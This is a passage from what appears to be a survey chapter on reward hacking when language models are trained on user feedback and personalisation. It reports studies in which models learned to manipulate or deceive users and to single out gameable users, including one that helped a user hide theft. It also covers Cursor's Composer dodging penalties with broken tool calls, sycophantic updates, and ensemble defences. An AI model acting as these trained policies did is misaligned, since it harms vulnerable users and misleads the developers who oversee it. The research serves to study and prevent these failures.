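This failure needs a different remedy from profile recitation. Penalising closing notes would not help a robot that never discovers how to run, and a stricter limit on how far the policy may move could make its problem worse. The experiments did not include language models, which usually start reinforcement learning able to write in a wide range of styles. Training may therefore fail fewer of their users, but someone who wants answers in a dialect that the reference model almost never writes could be in the same position as the user who wanted a speed of 5.

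## Simulation experiments in which the model influences or singles out users

A reward can record a user's approval correctly and still train a bad assistant. Suppose a user with a gambling problem asks a chatbot whether to buy more lottery tickets, and gives a thumbs up when it says yes. A reward model that predicted the thumbs up was right about the user's reaction, but the developer was wrong to treat approval as a measure of benefit.

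Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score for a response, $A$ the user's actual approval, and $V$ the true reward. The gap between score and benefit then has two parts:

$$\hat r - V = (\hat r - A) + (A - V)$$

As the developer collects more of the user's reactions, the reward model's error, $\hat r - A$, shrinks, but the difference $A - V$ does not. Predicting approval better can even make matters worse, because the policy can then learn more precisely which harmful answers a particular user will like.

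A policy can increase $A$ without increasing $V$ by changing what the user wants or believes. It can also identify users who already approve of harmful answers and behave badly only towards them. Researchers have produced both results in simulations. In both, the approval comes from the user, unlike in the earlier case, where a teacher misled a classifier about a student's type.

### A recommender that polarises its users

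Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simple model of a system that changes its users. A recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. Its state records, for each source, how many posts it has shown and how many of them the user clicked. It has no access to the user's click probabilities, which for a "strong left" user start at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others.

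Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Suppose the factor is always 1.2. If a recommender shows the strong left user 30 left-wing posts, the expected total is 12 clicks. If it shows four right-wing posts first and then 26 left-wing ones, the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts reaches the ceiling of 0.75, and the expected total is $4\times0.1+26\times0.75\approx20$ clicks.

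The team trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The recommender learned much the same strategy. It first tested how the user responded to different sources, then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and spent the second half of the session on posts from the user's own side. It showed centrist users, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise, what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with users whose click probabilities had not occurred in training.

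A simple baseline earned similar rewards without a strategy for polarising users. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had the highest click rate. Repeated training runs still converged on the polarising strategy. However, some of the baseline's reward may also come from polarisation, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it may polarise users a little by chance. Its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, and in the example with a factor of 1.2, three such posts would raise the click probability from 40% to 69%.

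Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect later preferences. They distinguish this from tampering with the reward function. The rule that turns clicks into rewards never changes, and the user is part of the environment in which the recommender acts, so recording clicks more accurately would not prevent user tampering.

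One possible remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks expected from a fixed model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's preferences would then not increase its reward. But a user who independently became interested in politics would keep receiving posts chosen for someone without that interest. A language model trained against a fixed user profile would have the same problem.

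The designers built a polarising effect into the simulation. The simulation is therefore evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in real readers.

### From clicks to conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

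| Setting | The user's situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Discusses a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft with a therapy chatbot | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
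| Political-questions | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals a view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open, safety-trained model from Meta. The same model played the user and rated responses from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where the team used GPT-4o-mini because Llama was not realistic enough. The team labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They then trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad and does not need pairs of responses. The updated policy held new conversations, and the team repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

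Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, although it conflicted with the model's safety training and the model could find it only by random sampling. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls this "a temporary loan" and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody notices. Three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training.

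The user changes less in these settings than in the recommender study. A therapy-talk conversation lasts one exchange, and the simulated user's instructions fix what they want to hear. In booking-assistance, the user approves because of a false belief. The policy's message alters what the user does next only in action-advice, where a user who takes the harmful action then reports a good experience, which can raise later ratings. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values.

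### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so the team divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly when it endorsed their harmful wish, while the others did so when it advised against it. The chatbot also received notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

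In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. According to the team's online summary of the study, the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the policy treated them. The team argues there that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text.

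The selection method may have helped. In a batch of 160 conversations, 2% is about three. If the team ranked both groups together and those three earned the highest ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten positive examples.

The notes on gullibility were an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues with an equal mix of gameable and non-gameable users. When the groups differed only in subtle features of the user's message, the policy distinguished them poorly after one exchange but easily after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, the policy had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users.

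In another version, the notes did not mention gullibility but said that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes on gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may be more careful with someone described as gullible, which makes harmful answers rarer at the start of training. Removing sensitive traits from a user profile would therefore not prevent targeting if a harmless detail correlated with them.

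The 20% figure would probably change in a population with few gameable users. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only if the user is at least 55% likely to be gameable. Weak evidence is enough to reach that threshold if half of users are gameable, but if only 2% are, the policy needs evidence that a gameable user is about 59 times as likely to produce as anyone else. The policy is therefore less likely to mistake ordinary users for gameable ones when gameable users are rare, but those who are easy to recognise get little protection.

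Singling out a few users also makes the harm harder for a developer to find. If the policy behaves badly with 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Backdoors are usually planted by an attacker, but here ordinary training on feedback produced one, with the user's profile as the cue.

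### Safeguards that missed the harm or moved it

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

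The tests were poor at detecting the behaviour. Training on feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A reader of the online summary proposed running the tests with each user's stored notes in the prompt. The team replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harm.

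The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to screen each conversation before training and remove those it classified as harmful. The team tried prompting the judge with a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the method failed in two ways.

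The judge missed subtle cases in booking-assistance and action-advice. Its instructions for booking-assistance stated that the user could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder for a user to notice than a missing ticket because it sounds like ordinary advice.

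In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy kept producing them, apparently because it extrapolated from the milder conversations that remained. Suppose the judge accepts a neutral reply rated 5, a sympathetic one rated 6 and a mildly approving one rated 7. The policy learns that more approval earns higher ratings and may go on to outright encouragement. Removing the encouraging replies stops the policy from learning from them directly, but the trend remains in the other examples. A filter would also have to remove that trend, which is much harder than finding harmful replies one at a time.

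### Asking for the rating later

Some of the harm depends on timing, because a customer who has just been told that a booking succeeded is satisfied until they arrive and find they have no ticket. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which the assistant can see every product's features and the customer has to ask about them. The true reward was −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable one.

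When simulated customers rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the true reward fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did.

Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and collected the rating only once the customer had seen the outcome. With this change, satisfaction and the true reward rose together. The simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate, as long as its outcome is independent of what the assistant told the customer, so that a false promise cannot improve it. Liang and colleagues also report an online study in which the method improved both outcomes and satisfaction for human participants.

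Having users rate a response later should help when their approval rests on a false belief, as in the booking-assistance simulation. It helps less if the user still wants encouragement at that point, or if the system has changed the user's preferences. For example, a reader polarised by a session of partisan posts may still be fully satisfied with it later.

### Other models and training methods

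In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four settings, omitting booking-assistance, with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. One language model supplied the reward and another judged how harmful the answers were. The researchers also measured how much worse the policy treated gameable users than other users.

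Larger models singled out gameable users less in therapy-talk (rank correlation with model size −0.84) but more in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features of the settings, including the model's role as a therapist and whether it had to infer that a user was gameable. Therapy-talk stated the user's vulnerability openly, while in the other two settings the model had to infer it from the style of the message, which larger models may do better.

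In therapy-talk, the simulated users also gave high ratings for tone and other harmless qualities, so the larger models' best-rated answers to gameable users were considerably less harmful than those of smaller models. How much a policy exploits people therefore depends partly on whether it can find a harmless answer that they like as much as a harmful one.

The training algorithm matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the others. With five samples, a harmful answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts will seldom appear. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a large pool of different users, so one rare harmful answer can enter the training data and spread. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that earlier safety training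 gives some protection when a model learns only from answers it commonly produces. Williams and colleagues had expected their results to hold for any method, since the cause is imperfect feedback. Together, the two studies suggest that the amount of harm depends on the training method, even though the incentive may well be the same.

All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and several belong to the same family, so the trends with size may not extend to today's largest models.

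Training on a whole audience's approval can also cause harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and vote share rose by 4.9% while disinformation rose by 22.3%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The models were persuading groups, so the experiments do not test whether a model singles out particular people.

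### What real users would have to be like

The most direct objection is that the designers wrote the vulnerability in. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, the instructions tell the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that users hate responses that refuse to engage with them. The experiment therefore assumes that harmful answers earn high ratings. Its findings are that the model learns to give such answers despite safety training, and that it gives them only to the users who reward them.

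Booking-assistance gives the policy even more help, because its instructions state that the user will not know about an error unless the assistant mentions it, and the tool fails every time. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, as is the good experience that follows harmful actions in action-advice. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the result on targeting still applies if even a small minority of real people reward harmful answers.

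That reply is reasonable about preferences, but real feedback is also much sparser. Every conversation in the simulation gets a rating on a ten-point scale, whereas only about one message in a thousand at Meta received a heart. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted at that rate, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from them, alongside roughly 980 from everyone else. A very large service could still collect enough feedback to learn from, particularly if vulnerable users react more often than others, but a small one probably could not.

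The experiments do not depend on training a separate model for each user, which companies rarely do. Williams and colleagues trained one shared policy on everyone's ratings, and it singled people out using the notes in its prompt. They expect separate models for each user to make the problem worse. By the same reasoning, ratings from paid annotators should carry less risk, because the policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on average.

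Simulated users may also react differently from real people. *UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users remained effective with real users in certain evaluations, but it measured useful assistance, not manipulation. A language model playing a gullible patient may accept flattery that a real patient would find absurd. One or two simulated exchanges also cannot reproduce forms of influence that work on people over weeks.

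Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing vulnerable people to such a model. They instead cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, some of them recent, a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the models would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer who would have been better off with a $420 refund mentioned that money was tight, and the assistant cited this as a reason to take a $150 voucher. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. In the nine open models, the rate of such arguments was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who disclosed financial strain than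 for those who said money was no issue. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

The models in this experiment targeted people because of an instruction, without any training on feedback. The experiment shows that recent models can use what a customer discloses against that customer, and that at least one rarely does. It is unknown whether training on user approval would make that model do so more often.

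Real people can also be influenced in this way. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which participants took advice from a GPT-4o adviser with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the adviser as helpful. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the bad advice.

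## Evidence from deployed chat systems

Companies that run chat services have described a few cases in which a reward changed how a model treated real users. Meta published the most detailed account, which describes a chatbot trained to earn heart reactions from users. OpenAI has described two other cases, one of which led it to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days. Other researchers have measured whether models agree with users more when the models can read a stored user profile, but nearly all of these studies test models that have already been trained, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training.

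### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They combined the reward model that predicts hearts with two others, one that scored helpfulness and one that scored safety. Each reward model had its own prompts and a weight that set its influence on training. The helpfulness and safety weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

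The team had good reason to trust the predictions, because across ten earlier models, none of them trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team then randomly assigned users to the three new versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
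| Change in hearts per message | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users gave more hearts. The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

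The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye after every message. Han and colleagues found repeated farewells only in the aggressive version, although the moderate version replied to one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often used a heart to close a conversation. The policy learned to write farewells, which had been a sign that a conversation had gone well.

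However, the farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a response's chance of a heart, the rise in farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Repeated goodbyes are clearly useless, but it is harder to say whether a more cheerful answer serves the user better. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and considered it useful only for tone and style.

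The team measured hearts per message, and a chatbot can raise that figure by ending conversations early, without pleasing anyone more. If a user's conversations become a fifth shorter and still end with one heart, the rate rises by 25%. Hearts per user would be a safer measure. The confidence intervals also treat every message as independent, although one person may send many. This hardly matters for the aggressive version, whose interval runs from 19% to 37%, but the moderate version's interval starts at 0.7%, so a small correction would make it include zero.

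### Choosing the weight on hearts

Han and colleagues limited the hack by comparing the three weights (a sweep). The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's increase in hearts and just over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, and it did not repeat its farewells. The team describes the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The gap of 0.25 means the baseline's response would win about 56% of comparisons with the aggressive version's. Against the moderate version's, it would win about 52%.

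A lower weight weakens the optimisation for hearts, much as stopping training earlier would, but it does not correct the reward model's preference for farewells. About 60% of the total rise in "bye" had already occurred at the moderate weight. All three runs included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the rise.

The separate sets of prompts may have made the hack easier. On a prompt from the hearts set, only the heart model scored the response, so a needless goodbye was not penalised for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The chat model would then still earn the reward for saying goodbye to someone who has just said goodnight, but not for saying it in reply to a greeting.

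Developers can sometimes repair the reward itself. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found two hacks while training its Composer model on interactions with users. The training program discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed terminal command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from the edits and it received no penalty for writing no code. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask fewer questions, so a change in how often an assistant asks questions doesn't reliably show whether it has improved.

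The heart model predicts an average user's reaction, so Meta's results apply only indirectly to personalisation. A personal version would have very little data, because at one heart per thousand messages, someone who sends 20 messages a day leaves about one heart every seven weeks. A reward for that person would have to rely mostly on patterns learned from everyone else, and would probably favour farewells too.

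### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

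OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious about the cause in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

According to OpenAI's second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

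OpenAI's tentative explanation, which it called an "early assessment", was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Neither account reports an experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs-up reward, which would have been the most direct test.

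The proposed mechanism is plausible, because adding a reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones. In Meta's aggressive version, adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. OpenAI did not disclose its weights.

Other data offer some evidence that user ratings favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. Much of this preference was reasonable, since many of the users' claims were correct. But when a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the gap grew from 9 percentage points to 23. In Community Alignment, a dataset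 with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2 points. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who gives the ratings and how the developer asks for them. Neither dataset contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

In its first account after the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

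### A quirk that spread from one personality setting

One of those personalities later led to another reward hack. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of a "Nerdy" setting. This case is closer to personalisation than the other two because a user's choice of personality is a very simple user profile.

Responses with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward for a nerdy style tended to score the responses containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Creature metaphors presumably scored higher because they seemed playful, and the policy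 learned to repeat them.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that setting as in responses with it. OpenAI believes the habit spread from one to the other during reinforcement learning, and that later training on the model's own responses reinforced it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. It had retired the setting in March 2026, and it also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

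The evidence about the cause is better here than for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI inspected the scores and tracked the habit through training. The harm was trivial, but more serious errors could spread the same way. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated feedback, the policy learned to treat users differently according to their profiles, whereas at OpenAI a reward meant for a small group of users changed the answers that everyone else received. A developer who checks a personalised reward only on its intended users could miss this effect.

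### Stored profiles and agreement

OpenAI's remark about memory raises the question of whether a model agrees with people more when it has information about them. Researchers have tested this by asking trained models the same question with and without a user profile.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot much as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The team then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer was at fault.

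Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 percentage points, while adding the conversations themselves raised it by 12. The increases were 33 and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of their effect. Unrelated conversations also raised the rate for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so not all of the increase depends on information about the user.

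Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these possibilities more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement in a conversation with a particular fictional user, and tested 14 models. A grading model judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, so models were not penalised for supporting correct claims. The table shows how much unwarranted agreement changed with different material placed before the message.

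| Material before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation in that user's character | +3.5 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.4 |
| Long conversations in a fictional user's character, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
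| A long conversation about science and coding | −1.5 |

The contrast between the user's own profile and a stranger's is good evidence that the profile's content matters and that longer prompts don't explain the effect. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The team wrote the messages to suit the profiles, so the average of 7 points probably overstates the effect in ordinary conversations.

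The way a system stores memories can also distort them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a related question, supplying either the whole conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. With the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on 5.7% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without context. With notes from one system, Mem0, it switched on 41.2%. On science questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

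Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the difference to notes that record the user's belief but omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the results on moral questions barely changed when the assistant had criticised the belief, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had also accepted the criticism. Memory could also help when the user's belief was correct, leading models to correct 72% to 87% of their own mistakes on the moral questions.

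A wrong note in an assistant's memory can influence many later answers. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents 1,600 tasks in which an assistant may write a user's claim into its memory and rely on it in a new conversation. Correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) adds that notes without false beliefs can also cause trouble, since models may flatter a user's self-image or defer to a stored claim of expertise.

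None of these memory experiments shows reward hacking. The models' weights stayed fixed, and only the text in the prompt changed. Earlier training on user approval may have made the models sensitive to profiles, but so could training to imitate human conversations or an instruction to personalise. To identify reward hacking, researchers would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

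Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, though without user profiles. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one on scores from a judge told to prioritise the value and the other on scores from a judge told to prioritise its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the judges' instructions from prompts that did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness still rewarded responses that "validate their views".

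After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to pursue the values gave unwarranted agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to pursue the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. Since the paired models differed only in their judge's instructions, the reward caused the gap. Twenty values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions, so the result does not mean that every well-intentioned reward increases sycophancy. An equivalent test of personalisation would compare a policy trained with the user's profile in the reward model's input with one trained without it.

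### What users' ratings leave out

Real users react in ways that a designer might not have written into a simulation, and a large service can detect small changes in their behaviour. Meta assigned users at random, so its test also gives good evidence that the new training caused the additional hearts. The test did not measure whether users benefited.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which what users approve of might conflict with what benefits them. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could lead a person to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations,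 those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

This pattern fits the concern that training on approval would encourage such conversations, but it does not show that training has done so. People who want validation may give more thumbs-up ratings whatever the assistant writes. Flagged conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

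Meta's test could also have missed harm to a small group. With a million messages for each version, it could not reliably detect a change in hearts of less than about 9%. If a new version served 2% of users so badly that they stopped giving hearts, total hearts would fall by only about 2%.

Some of the people harmed might give more hearts. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so even a delayed rating would probably miss the harm. To detect it, a developer would need to know what happened to users outside the chat, such as whether they lost money, and a chat service seldom has that information.

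## Reward-model ensembles

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so developers sometimes train several reward models separately and combine their scores. If the members of such an ensemble disagree widely about a response, at least some of them are wrong. Ensembles work well against errors that differ between members but do little against errors that all members share. Some of the hacks seen in personalised training probably exploit shared errors.

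### Why the members disagree

Developers usually build an ensemble by making about five copies of one pretrained language model, giving each a new output layer with different random starting values, and training them all on the same comparisons, each in a different order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the members differ in their fine-tuning seeds. Developers can also vary the seed of pretraining, the much more expensive stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text.

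All the members fit the same comparisons, so their scores must be similar for responses like those in the data, but can differ for other responses. Suppose the responses in the data are 100 to 300 words long, and three members have learned to add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points per 100 words. They predict that people will prefer a 300-word response to a 100-word one 69%, 73% and 77% of the time, and a small dataset may not be enough to show which prediction is most accurate. For a 2,000-word response, their length bonuses are 8, 10 and 12 points.

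Averaging the scores cancels part of the error. If each member's error has variance $\tau^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ members has an error variance of

$$\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier best-of-16 calculation, a reward model whose error had a standard deviation of 2 selected a response with an expected true reward of 0.79. Five such models with independent errors would raise this to 1.32. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five models would reach only 0.96, and an unlimited number would reach 1.02. Making the members' errors less correlated therefore helps more than adding members.

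### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For members with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, these are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{pen}}=\bar r-c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

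The constant $c$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to invented scores from three members, with $c=0.5$.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Hack that fools two members | 2.0, 1.9, 0.2 | 1.37 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Hack that fools all three | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |

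If two of the three reward models score the hack too highly, the mean score ranks it above the good answer, while the minimum score and the variance penalty rank it below. If all three score it too highly, every rule ranks it first.

The variance penalty works here only because its weight $c$ is large enough; below about 0.39, the hack that fools two members would win. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores, because halving every score halves the mean but divides the variance by four. With half-sized scores and the same $c$, the hack would win by 0.60 to 0.55. In personalised training, different users' rewards can be on very different scales, so a single weight could protect some users and not others. Taking the minimum score requires no weight, but one member that scores too harshly can cause a good answer to be rejected.

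Both conservative rules also need scores that are comparable between members. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt leaves its Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged. Suppose the third member's scores were all 3 points higher. It would give the hack 3.2 and the good answer 4.0, still a difference of 0.8 in favour of the good answer. But the minimum across members would now be 1.9 for the hack and 1.1 for the good answer, so the ensemble would rank the hack higher. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a more recent comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

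### A first test, with a model as the source of truth

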